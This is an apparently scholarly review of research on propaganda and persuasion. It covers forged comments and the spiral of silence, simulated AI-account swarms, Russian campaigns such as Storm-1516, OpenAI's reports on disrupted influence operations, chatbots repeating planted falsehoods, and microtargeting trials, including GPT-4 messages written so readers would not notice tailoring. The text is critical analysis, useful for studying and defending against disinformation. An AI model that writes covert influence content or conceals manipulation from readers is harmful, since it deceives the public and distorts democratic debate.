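Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German opinion researcher, described this process in 1974 as the spiral of silence. It depends on people's beliefs about what others think, and forged comments are an easy way to change those beliefs because most people have no better source for what strangers think. The cheerful posts that Chinese officials write under ordinary citizens' names might work this way too.

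Fisman and colleagues looked for this mechanism in the consultation experiment. After the videos, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 10 how unpatriotic they thought it was to propose changes to the law, and how unpatriotic others would think it. On average, participants rated their own disapproval at 5.1 and other people's at 5.6, so they believed others were less tolerant than they were. The emotional nationalist clip raised the rating of other people's disapproval by 1.2 points, while the calm one did not raise it and had no clear effect on critical comments.

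This fits the spiral of silence, but the emotional clip also raised people's own disapproval by 0.8 points, so some of those who kept quiet may have changed their minds about the critics. When the researchers controlled for both kinds of disapproval, the clip's effect on critical comments shrank by about 40%, but its effect on supportive comments didn't shrink. Beliefs about other people's disapproval may explain why some critics fell silent, but they don't explain why supporters spoke up.

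The team then tried to change second-order beliefs directly. Later that month they showed 536 new people either an emotional or a calm nationalist clip and told them that earlier participants had given critics an average disapproval score of 5.14, slightly below the middle of the scale. People who saw the emotional clip were about as likely to write a critical comment as people who saw the calm one. In the main experiment, the emotional clip had lowered the share who wrote critical comments by 4.6 points. Fisman and colleagues conclude that accurate information about others' views removed the effect.

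That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Everyone in the later group saw a video and got the information, so there was no comparison group that went without one or the other. The results show only that the gap between the two clips disappeared. For critical comments, the change in that gap between the two experiments is small enough to be due to chance. The change is clearer for supportive comments, where the gap had been 8.7 points. The two groups also took part on different dates, during a public argument about the law.

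Fear of the authorities could also keep people quiet, as Karpa's reminder about surveillance did in Kazakhstan. To check for this, Fisman and colleagues ran a list experiment with 312 people that included the statement that the government would punish citizens who voiced opposing opinions. They estimate that a little over 10% agreed, can rule out more than 20%, and consider this too low for fear to be the main explanation. But the clips silenced only about 5 people in every 100, so fear among 10% of participants could account for a good part of the effect if the same people were inclined to criticise.

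The comments were anonymous, which makes it harder to see why social disapproval would matter, but Fisman and colleagues point to earlier research in which social norms shaped behaviour even when nobody could identify the people involved. Another possible explanation is that people treat a majority as evidence. Someone who learns that most others support a law may doubt her own objections and fall silent because her view has changed. No experiment in this section separates people who changed their minds from people who only stopped talking. Researchers could separate them by asking the same people for their private opinion before and after they see the forged comments, then giving them a chance to speak in public.

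Telling people what others really think should help critics speak up only when they have underestimated their support. In the office example, a secret ballot would lead all 60 critics to speak up again. If only 20 people disliked the rule, the ballot would confirm that they were few and might silence them for good.

### Simulated swarms

These experiments used ready-made videos and fixed sets of comments. A newer worry is the AI swarm, a group of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to how people respond. Testing one on an unsuspecting public would be unethical, so some researchers simulate the public as well. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial social network in which language models play both the campaign's accounts and the ordinary users, called civilians.

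In the main runs, 1,000 campaign accounts targeted 10,000 civilians. A manager program gave the accounts private instructions, and the campaign went through ten phases, from studying the audience to adjusting the message. The researchers compared each run with another that had the same civilians and no campaign, and repeated the comparison 13 times. The campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each on a scale from 0 to 10. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

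These figures depend on a formula that the researchers chose. Whenever a civilian sees a relevant post, the program can change the civilian's score by

Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

where *p* is how persuasive an AI judge finds the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, *u* is a weight for that civilian, and *r* is a discount for posts already seen. *λ* is how fast opinion on the subject can change, *d* is the direction in which the post points, and *γ* is the judge's confidence. Doubling *λ* would roughly double the campaign's measured effect. The 13 repetitions show that the simulation gives consistent answers, but no number of repetitions could show that people behave like the formula. Olejnik and colleagues themselves say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

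The formula also leaves out much of what the human experiments found. If its weights are positive, as their descriptions suggest, a post can move civilians only in the direction it argues for, which rules out a backlash like the one among Kao's sceptics. The runs measured what civilians believed about Russia, insects and institutions, but not what they thought other civilians believed, so they missed what may be a swarm's main advantage, making a small group look like a crowd. The swarm was also very large for its audience, with one campaign account for every ten civilians.

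A simulation is more useful for following a campaign step by step. It records which posts civilians saw, which ones the judge considered relevant and which ones changed a score, and researchers can change one assumption at a time, such as how the platform ranks posts. The campaigns for Russia and for insects shifted opinion by the same amount, but civilians wrote about Russia nearly three times as often as about insects. In that simulation, at least, how much civilians wrote about a subject was a poor guide to how far opinion had moved. Defenders can also use the recorded runs to practise spotting coordinated accounts that look ordinary individually.

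Researchers could replace some of the guesses in simulations with results from human experiments. Lewandowsky's team measured how far ten comments shift people's estimate of what others think, and researchers could use that figure to simulate what happens as the estimate spreads through a network. The forecasts would still depend on how many people see the comments and how long the shift lasts, which researchers would have to measure outside the simulation.

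## Tracking real influence campaigns

Once a platform has identified a covert influence campaign, researchers can look for its posts in the feeds of people who have also answered surveys, and check whether their views changed. This lets them study exposure they couldn't ethically create, such as a foreign government's posts in voters' feeds during an election. The best-documented case is the work of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation closely linked to the Russian government. Its staff posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 presidential campaign, and Twitter later released data on their accounts.

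### Russian tweets in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans to their survey answers. The polling firm YouGov interviewed them three times between April and the end of October 2016, and asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from the accounts these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and looked for posts from the campaign's accounts. They could tell what was in a person's feed, but not whether the person had read it.

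About 63% of the respondents had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which would be 32 million of the roughly 51 million American adults then on Twitter. But most of them received very little. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. Even the average of 4 overstates what most respondents received, because more than half received no Russian posts in a typical week.

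The top 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures to Russian posts, and the top 10% for 98%. By the study's totals, the 15 or so most exposed people averaged around 30,000 Russian posts in their feeds over the eight months, while the least exposed 90% averaged about 10. The top 1% accounted for only 24% of exposures to news posts.

Most of the Russian posts reached respondents through retweets by people they followed. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. The posts, which investigators believe were meant to help Donald Trump, therefore mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for him.

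The researchers then compared each person's answers at the start and end of the campaign on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and on how far apart the candidates seemed. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions, see the candidates as further apart, or switch their votes to Trump more than other people did.

In October 2017 and again in November, Bail, Guay and colleagues surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week (*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, 2019). Using Twitter's list of 4,256 IRA accounts, they identified 44 people who first came into contact with one between the surveys, for example by liking one of its posts or following someone who mentioned it. They compared these 44 with 1,106 others on six outcomes, including feelings about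 the other party, political views and the political accounts they followed, and found no significant difference.

Contact with IRA accounts was most common among people who mainly followed politicians and commentators on their own side. Even for those who had contact, it made up about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

### What the null results rule out

The margins of error on these results determine how large an effect they can rule out. Eady and colleagues estimate that the Russian posts lowered the vote for Trump among their respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point decrease to a 0.78-point increase.

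At the top of that range, 0.78% of Twitter users would have switched from Clinton to Trump. About 21% of adults used Twitter, so the switchers would be 0.16% of all adults. Each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the margin would shift by about 0.33 points. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so even the largest effect in the range would not have decided that state, assuming its Twitter users resembled those elsewhere and were about as likely to vote as other adults.

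The evidence on attitudes is less precise. The researchers estimated effects of about 0.05 standard deviations and can rule out effects larger than 0.2 on 17 of their 18 measures. In Kao's experiment, two weeks of reading the *China Times* improved Taiwanese participants' views of China by 0.21 SD, so an effect almost that large could have gone undetected.

Bail's main comparison is weaker because one group had only 44 people, which gives a simple comparison a margin of error of about ±0.3 SD. The researchers also checked a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, in which 213 people came into contact with IRA accounts. Their self-described ideology had not become more extreme, but the researchers could not follow any other outcome for that long.

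The Russian posts were not randomly assigned, which matters most for the people who received many of them. A strong Republican who already preferred Trump in April could not switch to Trump by November. The results are therefore good evidence that the Twitter campaign moved few votes, but we can't infer much from them about how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. Eady and colleagues note that the results might have been different if other people had received the posts.

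There is also some evidence in the other direction. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that found that the frequency and tone of people's tweets changed after IRA accounts contacted them. The working paper describes these findings as correlational, and people can tweet more without changing their opinions.

Both studies cover only Twitter, but Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian material over two years. Neither covers the hacking that allegedly accompanied the posts and was meant to expose damaging information about opponents at useful moments.

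Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, because people who believed Russia chose the president had a reason to distrust the result. They did not test this idea or measure trust in elections. If they are right, most of the damage came through news coverage, which reached people whether or not they had seen a Russian post in their feed.

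### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy's shopping

Comparing people who received a campaign's posts with people who didn't misses any effect that reaches both groups. For example, someone who hears a Russian story from a friend, without learning its source, counts as unexposed. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, therefore measured how much a campaign changed what people talked about.

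Researchers have studied Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a campaign run by Russian-aligned operators. The operators use narrative laundering, which hides the origin of a story as money laundering hides the origin of money. They invent a story and place it online, often on a website made to look like a Western news outlet. They then pay influencers to share it, and ordinary users who don't know where it came from repeat it.

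Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign put out 11 stories claiming that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought luxury goods or property, presumably with Western aid money. The alleged purchases included yachts, a French vineyard, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

These stories are unusually easy to track because they contain words that people had rarely used about Zelenskyy before. For each story, the researchers chose keywords such as "Bugatti" and calculated the share of posts on X mentioning Zelenskyy that also mentioned the keywords. They did the same for Google searches, using Google's index of search interest. Then they compared the weeks after each story appeared with the four weeks before.

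The keywords also appear in posts that mock or debunk a story. To check whether accusations had increased, the team had an AI model classify 40,000 randomly chosen posts about Zelenskyy by whether they implied he was corrupt. The table shows the average for the 11 stories, with changes in percentage points from the four weeks before.

| Period | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts implying corruption | Searches with the story's keywords |
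|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| First week | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| Second week | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Third week | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

Chance could explain the changes in corruption posts after the first week and the third-week change in keyword posts. Posts mentioning Zelenskyy averaged about 75,000 a day over the whole period, so 7.6% of a typical week's posts would be about 40,000.

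The keyword result is strong evidence that the campaign caused the discussion, since little else would make people suddenly write about Zelenskyy and a Bugatti. The corruption result is less certain. Allegations of corruption also spiked in weeks without a Storm-1516 story, so other news could have contributed. When people checked 299 of the AI model's decisions, 87% of the posts it had marked as implying corruption actually did, but it had identified only 58% of the posts that implied corruption.

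Bots could have inflated the counts, although a French government investigation of the campaign found no widespread use of them. The results also held when the researchers dropped the fifth of users with the fewest followers. The rise in Google searches suggests that real people were curious too.

In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with two of the researchers, Linvill says any marketing company would be proud of a share of about 8% of the conversation. But that share doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Linvill describes the operators as aiming their stories at communities that want to believe them. A person who already despised Zelenskyy and now mentions a yacht has a new example for the same opinion. The count would also be the same whether 40,000 people each posted once or 4,000 people each posted ten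 times.

Each story also faded quickly. The researchers calculate that the 11 stories together raised the share of posts alleging corruption by about 10% over the 18 months, from roughly 10 posts in 100 to 11. They add that if the campaign's other stories were as effective, it influenced 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period. But the 11 stories are only 17% of the known output, and the list of known stories may leave out ones that nobody noticed.

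Warren and colleagues argue that a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's opinion, because politicians may take what their supporters discuss online as a sign of what those supporters want. In experiments, forged comments changed second-order beliefs like this one, but here the people who hold the belief vote on military aid. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story soon after it appeared and argued that anyone who voted to fund Ukraine was funding corruption. The study does not show that the story changed any vote in Congress, and Greene may have opposed the aid anyway.

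Fact-checkers examined nearly all the stories, often quickly. Yet posts debunking corruption claims made up less than 0.4% of the discussion of Zelenskyy, and posts supporting the claims outnumbered them by more than 27 to 1.

### More output from AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia in the same kind of laundering network, before and after its operators adopted generative AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the researchers examined nearly 23,000 of the site's articles and found that output had doubled while the articles stayed as persuasive as before. The doubled output does not mean that twice as many people read the articles.

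Storm-1516 has also sped up, producing fake stories in the first quarter of 2026 at twice the rate of a year earlier, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence says that a Russian military intelligence unit paid for the group's servers and AI tools. AI may not be the reason for the faster pace, since the operators may also have had more money or staff.

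AI companies can see part of this work because some operators use their products. OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence operations and publishes what it learns about them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds, including scammers and hackers, since February 2024. It found that these networks repeatedly added AI to methods they already used. For example, the Chinese operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and had ChatGPT write their posts. They also asked it for code to automate logging in and for help with reports to their bosses.

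### How far the operations spread

OpenAI rates the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. The scale has six categories based on how far a campaign's material travels beyond the accounts that posted it:

- **Category One:** the material stays on one platform, and nobody outside the campaign picks it up.
- **Category Two:** it either appears on several platforms or spreads to real users on one.
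- **Category Three:** it appears on several platforms and real users spread it there.
- **Category Four:** mainstream news media repeat it.
- **Category Five:** celebrities or other prominent people repeat it.
- **Category Six:** it leads to a government response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The scale is useful because investigators can observe these events from outside. But it records how far the material got, not how many people saw it or believed it. A single repost by a senator can move a story up several categories, even if most of the senator's followers scroll past it.

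OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a Category One case. People who were probably in China used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments and draw cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy. One of them called the accounts a "water army". Most of the posts that OpenAI found attracted little or no engagement. In experiments, ten hostile comments were enough to change readers' impressions of public opinion, but the experimenters showed those readers the comments directly.

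A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August spread a little further. Its operators used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed research centre in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. The institute's website listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from elsewhere. Other text looked machine-translated, including a reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", which left a Slavic word for traffic light untranslated. Typical posts got few views, although the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

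OpenAI gave its highest rating so far to an operation that used little AI-written propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described Dark Clark, its name for a Russian operation in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, and that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior.

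Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced much of the original material on the operation's fake research centre, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, so AI may have contributed to the campaign's spread. But the front organisation and its employees gave the operation credibility that a batch of generated comments would not have had.

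These cases suggest that AI has helped operators produce more material, but that the size of their audience still depends mostly on whether someone with a following shares it. OpenAI can report only on operators who use its models and get caught, and these may be less careful than the rest. An operation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's reports. Operators' reports to their superiors are also poor evidence of success, because operators have reason to exaggerate.

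### The Talarico video

In autumn 2026, AI-made videos of celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher attacking Democrats appeared on X before the American midterm elections. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees blamed Russia for a campaign against candidates for Congress. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes other videos that misused real people's names and photographs to spread false claims about two Democratic Senate candidates.

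On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Researchers, including the network analysis company Graphika, connected it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people had viewed it before X suspended the account that posted it, according to Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

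The number of viewers may be much lower than that. Four days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). It isn't clear whether they did so for this video. A view count on X can't be treated as the number of people who saw a post without checking for bots, and a high count may attract real viewers by making the post look popular.

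The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked AI tools about the accusation. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. These were general assistants that people use for everyday questions, unlike the chatbots that campaigns can run to persuade voters.

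Brandt blames a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have not yet published anything. A chatbot that searches the web for a new rumour may find only the rumour. Search engines have had the same problem for years, but they show a list of links instead of an answer. Brandt argues that a chatbot's answer gives the claim more authority than a social media post could. She also says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or only benefited from them.

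A test by a group that campaigns against disinformation suggests that the weakness is common when reliable sources are missing. In the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The researchers chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, so the figure doesn't show how often chatbots repeat propaganda in general.

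NewsGuard asked the questions about Talarico itself, so its test does not show how many voters asked them or what they thought of the answers. But the Clemson team's data show that people do look up stories like this. Searches for Zelenskyy's invented purchases were most common in the first week, when fact-checkers had had the least time to respond.

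## Trials of political advertising and microtargeting

Open political campaigns are easier to study than covert ones because a party or advocacy group can randomly choose which voters get its letters, calls and visits. Its opponents are campaigning too, so the trials measure persuasion among people who also hear from the other side. Most of the trials took place in American elections.

### Doorsteps, phones and letterboxes

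Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* to estimate how much campaign contact changes votes. They ran the new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. In the randomised studies, canvassers visited voters who had already answered a long online survey, confirmed who was at the door, and then followed either a political or a placebo script. Kalla and Broockman compared the two groups using a later survey. Everyone in the comparison had opened the door, so the result is a complier effect, meaning the effect on people who open the door to canvassers.

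In the last two months before a general election, doorstep conversations and phone calls raised support for the favoured candidate by 0.58 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Letters, leaflets, and television and online ads raised it by 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83). Both effects could be due to chance. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the older studies alone was that a campaign wins over about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

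Opponents did not know which voters were in which group, so their own letters and ads went to both groups alike. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out therefore does not explain why these averages are small. But most of the trials measured the effect of one extra contact, and many contacts could add up to an effect that matters even if each one's effect is too small to detect. Evidence on television and online ads was also thin, as they accounted for only four of the 16 estimates for impersonal contact.

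### Early persuasion and party labels

Campaigns seem able to persuade people months before a general election. Kalla and Broockman found four cases in which researchers had measured the effect of early contact immediately and again later. The table shows the change in support for the candidate the campaign backed, in percentage points.

| Type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
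|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, state legislature | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television ads, governor | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, US Senate in Ohio | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature special election | +5.8 | +1.9 | not measured |

Only the figures in the first column are clearly different from zero. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care about and have gone back to their usual party. Some of the decline may also be due to chance, because unusually large effects tend to shrink when measured again. The early Ohio canvass, for example, had no immediate effect on the presidential race. Still, all four effects shrank, and none of the three messages that campaigns tried again near the election clearly worked.

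Contact worked better where voters had no party label to go by. Working America's canvass before the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia raised support for its candidate by about 11 points within a week. The estimate was still 9 points just before the vote, but by then it was too imprecise to rule out chance. In North Carolina in 2016, the group's canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, with no measurable effect. They also left a leaflet about a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race, which raised support for the group's candidate by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 9 points. Some voters may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

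A few campaigns did change votes close to a general election, after unusual effort to find voters likely to respond. In 2008 an abortion-rights group in Oregon surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view. Many of them did not know that the Republican senator running for re-election often disagreed with them. The letters corrected that belief and moved votes by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6). Working America ran early experiments to learn who responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those people. According to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition. Part of that evidence is weaker because it compares contacted and uncontacted voters without random assignment.

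### Presidential ads in 2016

Television ads are hard to test in the field because a broadcaster cannot easily withhold them from a random half of the viewers. *The small effects of political advertising are small*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, instead reports survey experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans either current campaign ads or an ad for car insurance, then asked about the candidates. In all, they ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people.

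On average, an ad moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, about 1% of the scale's range. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points with a standard error of 0.7, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 2.1. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. Independents were no easier to persuade than Democrats or Republicans, and people in battleground states responded much like people elsewhere.

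This uniformity matters for microtargeting, which can only work if different people respond to different messages. The evidence for uniformity is good but not perfect. One test checked whether effects on voting intentions were the same across groups. The published *Errata* corrected its result from *p* = 0.96, which would mean no sign of any difference, to *p* = 0.096, which is borderline. The same test on opinions of the candidates did find differences (*p* = 0.0002). Coppock and colleagues conclude that effects vary a little around a small average, with no large effects in particular groups.

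Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that experiments like these probably overstate effects in the field. That may be why the 0.7-point estimate is larger than the 0.28 points Kalla and Broockman estimated for letters and ads, but both estimates are too imprecise to be sure they differ.

*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran on their own ads in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The archive was complete, so campaigns could not leave out ads that failed. Some ads worked better than others by a small but politically useful amount, so a campaign can gain by finding its best ad before buying airtime.

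### Candidates people know little about

Voters might be hard to persuade because they are loyal to their party whatever they hear, or because they already know so much that one more message adds little. For example, a voter might rate a candidate by averaging all the facts she knows, each scored from 0 to 100. If she knows nine facts that average 50, a new one worth 100 raises her rating to 55. If she knows 99 facts that average 50, it rises only to 50.5. She averages in the new fact the same way both times, but the second shift is a tenth the size.

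*When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) reports four survey experiments that tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 US presidential election. Messages were more persuasive when they contained more information or were about the candidate people knew less about. Some people abandoned their own party's candidate. The results suggest that party loyalty is only part of the reason campaign effects are small.

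If messages persuade by giving voters information, that would also explain why early messages work better than late ones and why primaries are easier to influence than general elections. The studies of broadcasting and newspapers fit this explanation too. NTV reduced the vote for a Russian party that was only months old, and the *China Times* mainly swayed Taiwanese voters who paid little attention to politics. But the trials behind this explanation were survey experiments, and in ordinary life the voters who know least about a candidate are often those who pay least attention to political messages.

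### Six weeks without political ads

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. A random subset saw no political ads in their feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. This tests the combined effect of all the political ads a person would have seen on the platform, rather than the effect of each contact separately.

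The researchers found that the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, opinions of the candidates, polarisation, campaign donations or belief that the election was legitimate. They also found no effect when they analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, to check whether the effects of the two parties' ads had cancelled out across the whole sample. Most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, and fundraising ads were the most common kind. The trial therefore shows the effect of the ads campaigns chose to run, but provides little evidence about the effect of spending the same money on persuading undecided voters.

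The result also does not rule out effects large enough to matter to a campaign. In a research brief from the Cato Institute, the researchers put the upper limit at 30 net votes for each extra $1,000 a party spent, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 votes per $1,000 for television ads. Facebook ads could therefore win several times as many votes per dollar as television ads without this experiment detecting an effect.

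Some evidence on turnout points the other way. *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) reports research on undisclosed ads that discouraged people from voting in 2016. The ads heavily targeted particular demographic groups, and people who saw them were less likely to vote than people who did not. However, the ads were not assigned at random. Advertisers may target people who are already unlikely to vote, and comparing viewers with non-viewers cannot fully separate this choice from the ads' effect.

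### What Cambridge Analytica claimed

Much of the public fear of microtargeting began with Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports that the firm used Facebook data from 50 million voters. It aimed to infer people's personalities from their online behaviour and write messages to suit each one. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed it could move voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their individual psychological weaknesses. The firm closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations.

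Researchers have since confirmed that computers can infer personality from online behaviour. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, cite a study in which a computer did this from 300 Facebook likes more accurately than people's spouses could. But knowing that someone is anxious or adventurous doesn't show which ad will change that person's vote. Simchon and colleagues consider the firm's real impact hard to establish and its claims "most likely exaggerated". A British parliamentary committee condemned this kind of targeting as highly invasive, a judgement that doesn't depend on whether it won any votes.

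### Choosing the best ad for each group

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested targeting based on data about how people respond to ads. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes two stages. In the first, in 2022, more than 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video ads about it. The ads concerned either the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, or a universal basic income. A machine-learning model then used the results to identify which ad worked best for which kind of person.

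The researchers then recruited more than 5,000 new people. Some saw the ad that had done best overall in the first stage, some saw a random ad, and some saw the ad the model chose for them. They needed new people because the top ad in any test scores well partly by luck. If they had judged the model on the data it had learned from, they would have mistaken some of that luck for skill.

The targeted ads shifted policy opinions about 70% more than the best single ad. An invented example with two equal groups of voters shows how targeting can produce a gain that large.

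| Ad | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A for everyone | 5.0 points | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Ad B for everyone | 0.4 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Ad A for group 1, ad B for group 2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

A campaign that can run only one ad picks A and moves opinion by 3.0 points. Targeting moves it by 5.1, which is 70% more, or 2,100 extra people in every 100,000. Targeting helps only because each ad does badly with the group it doesn't suit. If ad A were best for both groups, the campaign would show it to everyone and targeting would add nothing. That probably explains why the advantage in Tappin's trial appeared mainly on one of the two policies, since the same ad may have worked best for nearly everyone on the other.

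A 70% gain also adds fewer points when the starting effect is small. It would add about 0.5 points to the 0.7 points that Coppock and colleagues found for presidential ads. This estimate assumes that targeting helps as much with votes for famous candidates as with opinions about policies, which is doubtful because presidential ads moved different groups by similar amounts.

Using up to four characteristics to choose an ad worked no better than using one, such as party. One reason may be that dividing people into more groups leaves less data on each. Splitting 23,000 people by four yes-or-no traits gives 16 groups of about 1,400, and the researchers must then divide each group among all the ads. The benefit of targeting was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

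### Messages that GPT-4 tailored

Tappin's team chose among existing ads. A language model can write a new one for each reader, and Hackenburg and Margetts tested this with GPT-4 in July 2023. Their 8,587 American participants gave details such as age, occupation, religion and party. Some then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of those details. GPT-4 was instructed not to let the reader notice the tailoring. Others read a GPT-4 message written to persuade anyone, or one tailored to deliberately wrong details. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message raised support for its position, compared with a control group that read nothing.

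| Issue | Written for anyone | Tailored correctly | Tailored to wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All four | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Overall, the gap between correct tailoring and no tailoring could be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). Untailored messages were clearly better on China and NATO. None of the messages worked on renewable energy, probably because most participants already supported it. Tailoring messages to nine details instead of one made no difference.

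Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misunderstood what particular groups believe, or may have stereotyped them in ways that put readers off. They tested one model and one way of prompting it, and in a 2024 exchange with critics (*Reply to Teeny and Matz*) they agreed that their result does not show that AI personalisation cannot work. But a newer trial had a similar result. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and that neither tailoring the messages nor letting people discuss the issue with the AI was clearly better than a generic message.

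### Matching ads to personality

Simchon and colleagues tested something closer to what Cambridge Analytica had promised. They measured how open to new experiences their British participants were, and a language model estimated how much ten real Facebook ads would appeal to open-minded people. They then calculated the mismatch between each person and each ad as

mismatch = |*z*(person's openness) − *z*(ad's openness)|

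where *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below average. For each extra unit of mismatch, people rated an ad 0.07 points less persuasive in one study and 0.08 points less in a second, on a five-point scale. When ChatGPT rewrote ads to suit people high or low in openness, the effect was 0.03. With the older GPT-3 it was 0.01, which could be chance.

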